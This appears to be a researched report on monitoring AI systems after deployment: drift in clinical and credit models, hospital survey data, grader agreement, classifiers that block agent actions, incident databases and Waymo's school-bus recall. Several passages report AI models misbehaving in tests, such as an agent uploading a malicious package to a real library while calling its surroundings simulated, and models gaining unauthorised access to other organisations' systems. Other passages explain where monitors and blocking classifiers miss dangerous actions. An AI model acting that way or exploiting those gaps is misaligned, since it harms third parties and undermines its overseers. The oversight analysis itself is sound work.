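Testing more groups makes a false alarm more likely. If a buyer tests 20 groups, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%, assuming the tests are independent. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of groups, which allows each test a 0.25% chance. The hospital would then need about 44 cases from the affected group, which would take about 22 weeks to collect, still far quicker than relying on the average.

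Moderate declines in small groups remain hard to detect. To detect a rise in a group's error rate from 5% to 8%, the hospital needs 480 labels from that group, which would take more than four and a half years to collect by random sampling. It could cut the wait to 48 weeks by taking half of each week's labels from the group, but it would then have to weight the results when calculating the overall error rate, because the sample would no longer resemble its patients. It also has to decide in advance which groups to examine, so it may miss a failure that affects a combination nobody thought of, such as older patients whose images come from one particular scanner.

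### Estimating accuracy without labels

Some methods estimate accuracy before any outcomes are known. The simplest reweights old test results to match the current mix of cases. Suppose a program that reads eye photographs was right on 97% of clear images, 94% of average ones and 88% of poor ones when the buyer tested it. The test images were 50% clear, 30% average and 20% poor, so the overall accuracy was 94.3%. If the mix is now 35%, 35% and 30%, the estimate becomes 0.35 × 97 + 0.35 × 94 + 0.30 × 88, or about 93.3%.

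The reweighted estimate is correct only if accuracy within each kind of image has stayed the same, so the method can account for a covariate shift but not a concept shift. The buyer also needs enough old results for each kind of image. If a clinic's new camera takes pictures unlike any in the original test, the clinic has no results to reweight.

Another method estimates accuracy from the model's own confidence. If a model is well calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often it is correct, and it gives its chosen answers an average probability of 90%, about 90% of them should be right. But a model that was calibrated on the baseline data may not stay calibrated. In the lender's example, the scorecard would still predict 4.5% defaults after the true rate had reached 9%, and an estimate based on its probabilities would contain the same error.

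A more sophisticated method cannot solve this problem. If two groups of applicants have identical inputs but one defaults twice as often, the data available before the outcomes arrive are identical, so any calculation on them must give the same result for both groups. Methods can still estimate performance by replacing the missing labels with an assumption. These estimates are most useful when the buyer knows why the inputs changed and has reason to believe that the inputs still predict outcomes as they did before. Even a small random sample of labels provides some check on whether they do.

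How often staff overrule the system is not a reliable substitute for labels, because it measures whether they agree with the system rather than whether the system is right. Staff who have learned to defer to the system will overrule it less often, which makes its performance seem to improve. The override rate is still easy to measure, and a sudden increase deserves attention.

### When acting on a prediction hides whether it was right

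Outcomes can mislead even when they arrive promptly, because people act on predictions. Suppose a sepsis model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would develop sepsis without early treatment. Staff treat all 100 and prevent 15 cases. The hospital will then record sepsis in 25 of the flagged patients, so 75 alerts will look false when only 60 were. If another hospital's staff respond more slowly and prevent only five cases, 35 alerts will look correct, and the model will appear more accurate there even though staff made worse use of it.

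A bank that rejects a loan applicant never learns whether that person would have repaid, so it can check its scorecard only on the people it accepted. If the scorecard began to reject reliable customers, the default rate among accepted customers might not change. Du Pisanie and colleagues discuss a proposal to leave groups that cannot get credit out of the stability calculation, because the accuracy of their scores does not affect the bank's profits. This makes sense for a bank that wants to protect its income, but a regulator or a rejected applicant would want those groups included, because they are the people a faulty scorecard is most likely to harm.

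Fraud detection has a similar gap. If investigators examine only the transactions that a model flags, they will find few of the frauds it missed, and its miss rate will look close to zero.

The most reliable remedy is to let a few cases proceed without acting on the prediction. A lender that rejects 5,000 applicants a month could approve 50 of them at random, perhaps for small loans. Within a year it would begin to see outcomes for people it would normally turn away. Some of them will default, and the lender has to accept those losses to get the information. A fraud team could investigate a random sample of transactions that the model had passed.

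Hospitals have less freedom, since few doctors would agree to withhold a warning that might save a patient. They can use data from the months before launch, when the system runs but nobody acts on its scores, or introduce the system in some wards before others. In a lower-risk setting they can switch it on and off by day, as in the trial at the Polish colonoscopy centres. They can also record what staff did after each alert, so that an analyst can at least separate treated from untreated patients. The comparison will still be imperfect, because staff tend to treat the patients who look most ill.

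Feedback also affects retraining. If a hospital trains a new model on records from a period when staff were responding to the old one's alerts, the data will include many patients who had the warning signs, received early treatment and recovered. The new model may underestimate how dangerous those signs are. At the NIST workshops, one attendee asked how drift monitoring changes when the loop between monitoring and intervention is tighter. Rao and colleagues list this question among the difficulties in detecting drift but do not answer it.

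### How many hospitals check their models

The best figures on how many buyers do any of this come from the American Hospital Association's yearly survey of hospitals. The association sends it to chief executives and asks that the person who knows most about the hospital's health IT fill it in. Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and colleagues analyzed the 2023 answers in the journal *Health Affairs*, and *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools for accuracy* (McDill, 2025) describes their analysis. About 65% of hospitals used predictive models, and Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers* reports that 79% of those used models from the company that supplied their electronic health records.

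*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) analysed the 2024 survey, to which about half of hospitals responded. It weighted the answers to represent all non-federal general hospitals. Its figures count a hospital only if the hospital checked most or all of its predictive models on its own data.

| Share of hospitals using predictive models | 2023 survey | 2024 survey |
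|---|---|---|
| Hospitals in the analysis, including non-users | 2,425 | 2,174 |
| Evaluated accuracy locally | 61% | 65.6% |
| Evaluated bias locally | 44% | 52.9% |
| Monitored models after deployment | – | 53.3% |
| Did all three | – | 46.7% |
| Did none of the three | – | 32.6% |

The figures for accuracy and bias rose, though different hospitals may have answered in the two years. In about a third of the hospitals using these models (32.6%), most models in use had not consistently had any of the three checks. This group includes hospitals that had checked a few of their models, so the share that checked none is smaller.

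In the 2023 data, hospitals that had built their own models were more likely to evaluate them than those that used a vendor's, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. Hospitals with higher profit margins and those in larger groups also did more evaluation. Safety would require the reverse, because a hospital that buys a finished product knows less about how it was built, and a small rural hospital's patients are more likely to differ from those in the training data. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*, Nong and colleagues thought that some hospitals might skip evaluation because of its cost, because they lack technical skill or a financial incentive, or because they underestimate the possible harm or believe nobody requires it.

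The survey probably overstates how well hospitals monitor their models, because hospitals report their own conduct and those with good practices may be more likely to respond. The wording is also broad. The American Hospital Association's *2025 AHA Annual Survey Information Technology Supplement* (2025) asks what share of models have had "post-implementation evaluation or monitoring of accuracy, bias or impact". A hospital that checked a model once, a year after installing it, could count that model, just as a hospital that runs a CUSUM every week could. The questionnaire does not ask how often hospitals check, what method they use or whether a check has ever led them to switch a model off.

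A successor study, *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, October 2026), analyzed 2,203 hospitals from the 2025 survey, which had a response rate of 55%. It found that 69% of hospitals used predictive AI and 77% used generative AI, which produces text such as notes of a doctor's conversation with a patient. The 2025 questionnaire asked about local evaluation of both kinds, but the study reports only adoption, where the models came from and what hospitals used them for.

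Hospitals may be adopting AI faster than they are adding checks on it. The share of hospitals with generative AI built into their electronic records rose from 31.5% in 2024 to 61% in 2025. In the 2024 data, 61% of the hospitals that consistently did only one of the three checks on their predictive models had already adopted generative AI, compared with 40% of those that did all three. Hospitals that did all three were more likely to be planning to adopt it within a year. In November 2026, ECRI was still looking for hospitals to help it develop a framework for evaluating AI devices after deployment.

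## How conversations and agent actions are monitored

Conversations and agent actions rarely come labeled as right or wrong. A chatbot's answer can be accurate but leave out a vital warning, and an agent can finish its task but delete something useful along the way. Before a buyer can track an error rate for such a system, somebody has to decide what counts as an error and find a way to check thousands of conversations a day.

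### From the log to a person who can act

Monitoring starts with the log. A useful chatbot log includes the user's messages, the replies, any documents the system consulted, and the versions of the model and system prompt. An agent's log also needs to include every tool call (a command or request the agent sends to other software) and its result.

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested a monitor that was given only the conversation. The experiment inserted faults into correct runs of a simulated support desk, so the right verdict on each run was known. A language model then judged the runs from the customer's request and the final reply. For four kinds of fault that left the reply unchanged, it flagged 34% to 76% of the faulty runs, but it flagged the matching clean runs just as often because the text it received was identical. Buyers should therefore ask how often a monitor flags clean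 runs, as well as what share of faults it catches.

Having a large model read every log is expensive, so the first check is usually a cheap filter, such as a list of words or a small classifier (a program that sorts text into categories). If a large model costs one cent per conversation, grading a million conversations a day costs $10,000. A filter that sends it only 2% of them reduces the large model's daily cost to $200.

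Conversations that the filter flags go to a grader, a language model with written instructions for judging another model's output. Researchers call this method "LLM-as-a-judge". Under one set of instructions in *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), the grader must name the kind of misbehaviour, rate its severity and quote the evidence. A human reviewer can use the quotation to check quickly whether the alarm makes sense.

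People then read some of the flagged conversations and a random sample of the rest, and pass serious problems to someone who can change the system. Human review can find defects that automatic checks miss. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. A test program played the customer, and a grader marked each conversation on whether the agent understood the customer's intent, kept to the brand's voice and personalised the service. In one batch of 100 conversations, the automatic pass-or-fail check failed none, but human review confirmed 23 defects.

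The grader's notes had often described such problems. In a set of 220 conversations, it noted a suspected bug in 125, and 114 of those notes concerned the customer's cart or the step that confirms an order. The grader had no category for these faults, so it filed 113 of the 114 under "brand voice". It did the same with a scenario in which a customer mentions a dairy allergy and then tells the agent to confirm the order anyway. None of the notes affected the result, because the automatic check failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, did not respond or broke a fixed rule.

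Adding the missing categories and sending severe notes to a person would be an easy improvement. It would still miss faults that appear only when a grader compares several turns, as when "confirm my order" refers to an offer made three turns earlier. Zhang and colleagues studied a single agent and deliberately included many difficult conversations, so the check would probably miss a smaller share of faults among ordinary customers. Human review is also imperfect. When two people independently read the same 80 conversations, one found 15 defects and the other nine.

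### Blocking an action or finding it later

A blocking check runs before an output takes effect, while a later review uses the log. PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds, so only a blocking check could have prevented the loss. But a blocking check has to run quickly and can use only the conversation so far, and each false alarm interrupts someone's work. A later review can use a slower model and cover the whole conversation, but it may come too late to help, as when Anthropic found the false police tip after 72 days.

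Chatbots usually display a reply as they generate it, so any check that can block the reply has to work on unfinished text. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) describes a small classifier that scores the reply at a few checkpoints and stops the reply if the score indicates it is unsafe. By then the user may have read something harmful. The system can hold back the first words until the first check, which slightly delays the reply.

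*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) compared several monitors of this kind on malicious requests and toxic content. All kept false alarms within the chosen limit, but the share of harmful outputs they caught varied greatly, depending on whether training had prepared the underlying classifier for unfinished text. A buyer therefore learns little about how many failures a monitor will miss from a vendor's promise about false alarms.

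Monitoring an agent requires judging its actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a setting in which a classifier approves or blocks the coding agent's riskier actions so that the user doesn't have to. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, because a persuasive one might skew its decision. A fast first stage leans towards blocking, and a slower second stage reconsiders whatever the first flagged.

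| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but also misses more of the dangerous actions. The 17% figure comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

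When the classifier blocks an action, the agent can try another approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the program stops and asks the user. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a stricter rule for the company's own security tests, in which a classifier blocks any attempt to escape the test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. This makes sense where an agent is likely to keep trying, but it would irritate users in everyday work, where most blocked actions may be harmless.

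In an experiment reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), only 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers refused a clearly dangerous command when asked for permission to run it partway through a coding session. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more permission requests.

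This is good evidence that people stop reading requests when they come often, but weaker evidence about how carefully an engineer would protect a company's live database, because the testers worked in an artificial environment and had nothing of their own to lose. Anthropic, which sells the product, still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Why most alarms about rare harms are false

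When harmful conversations are rare, even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a chatbot has one million conversations a day, 10 of them harmful. If its monitor catches 90% of the harmful conversations and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others, it produces about 9 true alarms and 1,000 false ones. Less than 1% of the flagged conversations are harmful. At five minutes each, reading all 1,009 would take 84 hours, which is a full day's work for more than ten people.

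A second stage makes the work manageable. If a grader rereads the flagged conversations and keeps 90% of the true alarms but only 2% of the false ones, about 8 true and 20 false alarms remain. One person can read these in under two and a half hours, and more than a quarter will be true alarms. However, the system now misses about two harmful conversations a day instead of one.

The calculation assumes that the grader makes different mistakes from the first monitor. If both are based on the same model, both may wrongly flag the same innocent conversation, and more false alarms will remain. Human reviewers can also make mistakes. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct alarms about flawed training environments as false, which left those environments in use for longer.

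Neither stage covers conversations that the first monitor did not flag, so buyers also need a random sample. If staff read 300 random conversations a day, a fault that affects 1% of conversations has a 95% chance of appearing in the first day's sample, even if nobody wrote a filter for it. But the sample would include one of the ten harmful conversations only about once a year. Filters are better at finding rare faults that somebody expected, but both methods may miss a fault that is rare and unexpected.

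Staff can also learn a lot from conversations on which graders disagree. *AICompanionBench* (2026) used six models to screen 8,666 conversations between people and AI companions. Researchers then read all 1,595 that exactly four models had labelled unsafe, because these were less certain, and 700 that at least five had labelled unsafe. Such a selection helps improve the graders, but staff cannot use it to estimate how common unsafe conversations are.

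To estimate how common a fault is, an analyst can correct the number of alarms for the monitor's known errors. The Rogan–Gladen estimator, which comes from medical screening, does this with the formula

true rate = (*f* + *c* − 1) / (*d* + *c* − 1)

where *f* is the share of conversations flagged, *d* is the share of faulty conversations that the monitor catches, and *c* is the share of good conversations that it correctly leaves alone. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which a monitor flags 10% of conversations, catches a fifth of the faulty ones and never flags a good one. The true rate is then 50%.

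The formula is of little use for rare harms because a small error in the assumed false-alarm rate can greatly change the estimate. In the example with a million conversations, suppose the monitor wrongly flagged 0.11% of harmless conversations instead of 0.1%. It would raise 1,109 alarms, and an analyst who still assumed 0.1% would estimate 121 harmful conversations a day when there were 10. The formula also fails if a monitor never raises an alarm, like the check on the coffee agent. Only human review can then show whether the system is safe or the monitor doesn't work.

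### How well graders agree with people

Researchers usually test a grader by comparing its verdicts with people's. The simplest measure is the percentage of cases on which they agree, but this is misleading when one verdict is much more common than the other. If one conversation in 100,000 is harmful, a grader that approves everything will agree with a perfect reviewer 99.999% of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is (*a* − *e*) / (1 − *e*), where *a* is the observed agreement and *e* is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. In *AgentLTL* (2026), a model grader and a rule-based program both judged whether agents' answers were supported by the information the agents had retrieved. They agreed on 77.6% of 1,917 runs. However, the grader accepted only 6.4% of the answers and the program accepted 20.9%,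 so they would have agreed on about 75.4% by chance (0.064 × 0.209 + 0.936 × 0.791), which gives a kappa of only 0.09.

Comparisons with people have given better results. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies, ten of which reported a kappa between a grader and human experts, with a median of 0.78 and a range of 0.59 to 0.88. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) tested chatbot replies for rule violations and found a kappa of 0.71 between the grader and people, and 0.76 between two people. *SLR-Eval* (2026) found almost no difference on software designs, with 0.74 between a grader and a person and 0.75 between two people. On some tasks, therefore, replacing one human reviewer with a grader would hardly change how much reviewers disagree.

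Comparing a model's judgments with people's can only show so much, because people do not always agree with each other. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) compared a model with a few human raters at sorting reports of injuries involving driverless vehicles. Average agreement (kappa) was 0.69 between the model and a person but only 0.56 between two people. Li and colleagues describe a grader that agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases but with the majority of experts in only 51%, and a vendor could truthfully advertise either figure.

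Agreement also varies by kind of failure. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested three graders on replies to users who showed signs of psychosis. The graders' kappa with the human consensus ranged from 0.56 to 0.75, and a majority vote of the three scored 0.74, no better than the best grader. For individual criteria, the vote's kappa ranged from 0.34 to 0.97. A buyer who cares most about one kind of failure needs the figure for that kind, preferably measured on the buyer's own conversations.

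Whether a monitor catches a failure can also depend on whether it reads the model's written reasoning. In a security test, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a real public software library while writing that its surroundings were simulated. When Anthropic later ran a monitor on the record, it flagged about 1% of the model's actions with the reasoning included and about 50% with it removed. In a different model's run, however, the monitor raised an alarm only when it could read the model's remarks about the harm it had done. Monitoring each run twice, once with the reasoning and once without, would have caught both failures.

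### What the vendor and the buyer can each see

A vendor can notice patterns across customers. If a fault occurs once a month at each of 1,000 hospitals, each hospital sees what looks like an isolated mistake, but the vendor could find about 33 cases a day. The vendor usually cannot tell whether a wrong answer led to a wrong dose, while a hospital can find out only for its own patients.

Vendors can also search transcripts on a scale that no buyer could match. In September 2026 Anthropic described a search of roughly 481 million transcripts, from sources including its security testing team, other evaluations and training, for cases like those in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. The search found the four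 incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that one of the four happened in January but Anthropic did not discover it until August, and that almost no other developer could carry out such a search.

The vendor can do a search like this only if it has the records. Some contracts have a zero-retention clause, which forbids the vendor from storing a customer's conversations after processing them. Some buyers run a model on their own servers and send the vendor nothing.

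| Arrangement | What the vendor can examine | What the buyer can examine |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor hosts the system and keeps logs | Conversations, within its privacy rules | Whatever records the product provides |
| Zero-retention contract | Each request while processing it | Its own logs, if it keeps any |
| Buyer runs the model itself | Only what the buyer sends | Everything it chooses to record |
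| Employee uses a personal account for work | Conversations, perhaps without knowing the employer | Usually nothing |

The last arrangement worried people at the NIST workshops, where Rao and colleagues heard that employers often do not know which systems their staff use, especially on personal devices.

Under a zero-retention contract, the vendor can still block a dangerous output as it happens but cannot go back and look for a fault it learns about later, so the buyer has to keep its own logs and run its own grader. A hospital that is not allowed to send patient records to another company can use a small grader on its own computers. Li and colleagues note that small graders cost less to run but may agree less closely with the strongest models.

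A buyer can add its own blocking checks too. Gusto, a payroll software company, sends its agents' tool traffic through an intermediate server that inspects it and restricts the agents' permissions, according to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*. These checks run before Claude Code's own classifier decides, so Gusto does not depend entirely on the vendor.

### Privacy objections

The main objection to monitoring is that it means reading private conversations, some of which concern people's health or their employers' secrets. False alarms make this worse because they lead people to open innocent conversations. In the example with a million conversations, people would open 1,000 innocent ones a day if they reviewed everything the first stage flagged, but only about 20 if they reviewed only what the second stage flagged. Reducing false alarms therefore protects privacy as well as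 saving work, though a program still reads every conversation.

Another way to protect privacy is to monitor only overall patterns of use. Rao and colleagues discuss Clio, a tool that reports how people use an AI system without showing individual conversations. This protects privacy at the expense of detail. A summary could show that many users are asking about drug doses, but it would probably not reveal ten harmful conversations in a million. Removing names from individual records doesn't fully protect privacy either, because the times and details of someone's activities can be enough to identify them.

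A vendor can also ask customers for permission to analyse their data. When Anthropic compared harmful actions in sessions with and without auto mode, it used only accounts that had agreed to this. However, customers with confidential work are less likely to agree, and their sessions may go wrong in different ways.

Deleting logs early reduces the damage from a leak but limits how far back anyone can investigate. If Anthropic had deleted its test records after 30 days, it could not have found the false police tip. Unless the law sets a minimum period, a buyer might keep full logs for a few months and then only the flagged conversations and a random sample. Buyers have another reason to keep some record of a model's behaviour in use, which is harder to predict when the model can recognise a test.

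### Complaints as a signal

Users can report faults that no filter was designed to find, and they often know what happened after the conversation ended. But a new problem is hard to notice among the usual complaints. Suppose a vendor normally receives 500 complaints a day, and a new fault that garbles text affects 10,000 people in one day. If one in 200 of them complains, the 50 extra complaints are only about twice the normal daily variation, so the vendor may dismiss them as chance. If the vendor sorts complaints by subject and normally receives five a day about garbled text, an increase to 55 is easy to see. A grader can sort the complaints, and people can check a sample of its work.

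A complaint is much more useful if it comes with the conversation. Anthropic's engineers often lacked the conversation in 2025. A report button can ask the user for permission to share it, and can automatically attach the time and the model version. Staff can then add the case to the buyer's regression suite.

Complaints to a buyer's help desk may never reach the vendor. Help desk staff may assume that the user made a mistake, or fix the one bad answer and close the case. If 1,000 buyers each close one case a month this way, the vendor misses a pattern that only it could have seen. Buyers can avoid this by reporting every confirmed fault to the vendor, with personal details removed, even when it seems trivial.

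Some failures produce few complaints because the people harmed, such as wrongly rejected job applicants, do not know that the buyer used AI. To hear from them, the buyer has to tell them that AI played a part in the decision and name someone who can look into it.

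## Who has actually noticed failures: incident databases, medical devices and driverless cars

Companies rarely publish the faults they catch early in their AI systems, so it is hard to tell how often they find a fault before anyone else does. The public evidence comes mainly from news reports, forms that medical device makers send to the US government, and records of driverless cars.

### A study of 480 incidents

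In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (May 2026), Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz tried to count who had noticed AI failures. They started with the 1,365 records in the AI Incident Database and kept 1,123 that dated from 2020 onwards and seemed relevant to oversight after sale. They cut these to 568 by removing deliberate misuse and pure misinformation, then removed scams, impersonation, copyright disputes and other marginal cases in two rounds of manual review. The remaining 480 are mostly unintentional failures.

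Software then searched the reports on each incident for keywords. Words such as "recall", "suspension" and "shutdown" counted as evidence that somebody had withdrawn the system. By this measure, 57.5% of the incidents led to a withdrawal of some kind, usually after harm had occurred and outsiders had complained. A keyword search can misread a sentence such as "the company refused to suspend the service". The researchers leave a comparison with expert judgement to future work.

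The organisations' own monitoring detected 24 of the 480 incidents, or 5%. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and lawsuits exposed the other 456. Mumtaz and colleagues also scored the incidents against Article 72 of the EU AI Act, which requires vendors to monitor high-risk systems after sale. They rated 87.5% of the internally detected incidents as fully or partly compliant, against 5.3% of the rest.

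The 5% figure probably understates the share of faults that companies find, because a fault that a company fixes quietly seldom reaches a public database. Suppose companies find 500 of 1,000 faults and outsiders find the other 500. If 1% of the faults that companies find and 20% of those that outsiders find become public, the database will contain 5 from companies and 100 from outsiders. Companies then appear to have found about 5% of the faults, when they actually found half. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge this bias. In the cloud services study that Sidhu and colleagues cite, which used companies' internal records, automated monitors reported more than 60% of the incidents. But those incidents may include many outages, which software detects more easily than wrong answers.

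The 17-fold difference has a more basic flaw. The researchers scored each incident's compliance with Article 72 using both keywords about monitoring and the way the incident came to light, so incidents that a company detected itself were already more likely to score well. The detection method did not determine the score alone, since three of the 24 internally detected incidents still fell short, but nobody can tell how much of the gap would remain without it. The researchers' significance test doesn't help, because it checks whether detection and compliance are independent, and the coding had already linked them.

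"Compliance" is also a misleading word, because Article 72 of the EU AI Act, adopted in June 2024, did not yet apply to high-risk systems when the study appeared. The sample also goes back to 2020 and is not limited to the EU. The 77.1% of incidents coded as non-compliant are those where no evidence of monitoring was found in the public record. News reports may omit such evidence, since a journalist writing about a wrongful arrest has little reason to describe the vendor's monitoring programme.

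The study is therefore good evidence that outsiders find most of the failures that become news, but poor evidence of how many faults companies find or how much monitoring improves their conduct.

### How the databases collect cases

The AI Incident Database groups news reports and other documents into entries, normally one per incident. Anyone can submit a report, and a public ranking of contributors encourages people to send more. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor follows reputable news outlets for reports of harm. Both depend heavily on what journalists cover, and *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* notes that such databases contain too many sudden, dramatic events reported in English and too few slow or widely spread harms. For example, journalists will probably report a driverless car hitting a child but not a credit scorecard rejecting slightly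 too many reliable borrowers.

As with agents' accidents, a count of recorded incidents is not a rate. It is roughly the product of three quantities:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms reported

The first of these is exposure, or how much people used the product. Suppose a database records 50 failures of a product in one year and 100 in the next. If people used the product three times as much in the second year and reporting stayed the same, the failure rate fell by a third. The count could also double with no change in use or the failure rate, if journalists became twice as likely to cover a failure.

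Even counting the incidents is difficult. A search of the AI Incident Database, done for the classification framework, looked for conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. It found two entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. A language model estimated that the two entries covered two cases and the 12 covered between 10,014 and 110,025, apparently because some entries drew on broad statements about large numbers of users. The number of entries therefore rose sixfold, while the estimated number of cases rose at least 5,000-fold. Neither figure measures how often chatbots fail in conversations about self-harm.

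The framework's remedy is to estimate exposure separately, from sources such as surveys and company reports, and compare its growth with the growth in harm. If the plausible range for either spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst should give no estimate. This rule is sensible, but for most AI products it will often prevent an estimate, because vendors seldom publish usage figures.

### Medical devices

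Makers of medical devices in the United States must legally report harm, so records of device failures depend less on journalists. A manufacturer generally has 30 days to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) after learning that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again, so the records include some near misses. Hospitals have ten working days to report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. They do not have to report malfunctions, although their staff are often the only people who see them.

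Babic and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, searched the FDA's database for reports on 823 AI devices. They found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023, nearly all about a handful of products, so most of the devices had none. Those devices may have been safe or rarely used, or nobody may have recognised their mistakes.

The reporting form suits a device that breaks, such as a pump that stops. But suppose a vendor discloses that its program for reading scans misses 10 cancers in every 100, and after a hospital replaces its scanner, the program misses 20. Staff learn of the missed cancers one at a time, often months later, and each looks like one of the misses they were told to expect. No single case is clearly a malfunction, and the form covers only one event, so it has no place to record a change in the rate. Babic and colleagues conclude that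 the reporting system is poorly suited to distribution shift and that many reports lack basic information about what happened.

Recalls are a second source of evidence about failures. In a recall, a company corrects or removes a product, and a software update can count as one. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025, *JAMA Health Forum*) examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of the devices (6.3%) had 182 recalls between them. The most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement, followed by delay or loss of function. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

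Lee and colleagues connect the early recalls with a lack of clinical testing, since many devices reach the US market without a trial in patients. That is plausible, but early recalls would look common in any young market, because a device that the FDA authorised in mid-2024 could only have had an early recall by November of that year. Publicly traded companies made about 53% of the devices and accounted for more than 90% of the recalls. Pressure from investors to launch quickly might explain this, but so might larger sales or better complaints departments. A fair comparison would require the number of patients examined with each device.

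A company can recall a device only after someone notices the fault. Outside researchers, not a device report, revealed how poorly Epic's sepsis model performed at Michigan. Many hospitals do not consistently monitor the predictive models they use, so they may have nothing to report.

### The crash-reporting order

Collisions are harder to overlook than missed diagnoses. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving. An amended version of the rule, Standing General Order 2021-01, took effect in June 2025. For driverless cars, it requires companies to report a serious crash within five days of learning about it. Serious crashes include those in which someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag inflates, or the car hits a pedestrian or cyclist. Lesser crashes go into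 a monthly report if the damage probably exceeds $1,000.

On 23 January 2026 a driverless taxi owned by Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The child had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV and, according to Waymo, had minor injuries. According to NHTSA (2026), Waymo told the regulator the same day and filed the required report on 28 January.

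The order applies only to crashes. It does not require a company to report a driverless car that breaks a traffic law but hits nothing, even if the car narrowly missed somebody. It also does not require companies to report how far their cars have driven, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the crash reports alone.

### Waymo and the school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop and stay stopped for a school bus that is flashing its red lights with its stop sign extended. Cameras on the Austin Independent School District's buses record vehicles that drive past, and the district sends their owners tickets. The cameras recorded 19 violations by Waymo's cars between the start of the school year in August 2025 and 20 November, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. In one, the car stopped for a student and then drove on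 while the student was still in the road. Nobody was hurt, so these were near misses, though each also broke a safety law.

The district had the recordings for weeks without recognising the pattern. Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the district's police, said in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* that bus drivers had not reported any of the incidents. The district reviewed its footage because of a similar case in Atlanta, where a television station had broadcast a video of a Waymo car driving around a bus in September. The same video led NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October, and the opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), gives "Media Reports" as the reason. In it, NHTSA also notes that Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week and judges that similar incidents had probably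 happened before.

Waymo gave its own account in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the regulator, NHTSA. The cars already had a feature meant to stop them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on. As with one of Anthropic's bugs that summer, a change in one part of the software had exposed a problem in another.

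| Event | Date | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Fault began | Release of 20 August 2025, in wide use by mid-September | Atlanta's schools had recorded violations since May |
| First known violation from this fault | 22 September | Nobody was hurt |
| Detection | October, when Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour | A video from Atlanta was already public |
| Notification | 10 December, when Waymo filed the recall | NHTSA had been investigating since 17 October |
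| Fix | 5 to 17 November | Violations continued |

Waymo says that its own monitoring found the event of 22 September, and that its engineers identified the fault while analysing a rise in the rate of such events. Phil Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety, disagrees, arguing in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that the company acted only when public pressure began. The recall report does not settle this, because it gives no date for when anyone at Waymo first recognised a problem. The AI Incident Database entry on the case contains a news report about the school district's complaint. A researcher coding the case from that report would probably record external detection, while one using Waymo's filing would record internal detection.

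It is also unclear whether a single fault caused all the violations. Waymo attributed 12 citations to the fault, fewer than the district's 19. Koopman points out that in many of the videos the car did not visibly stop or slow down, which does not fit the explanation that it stopped and then moved off too early. Education Week (2026) reports nine violations in Atlanta since May 2025, and any before the August release must have had another cause.

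#### Violations after the fix

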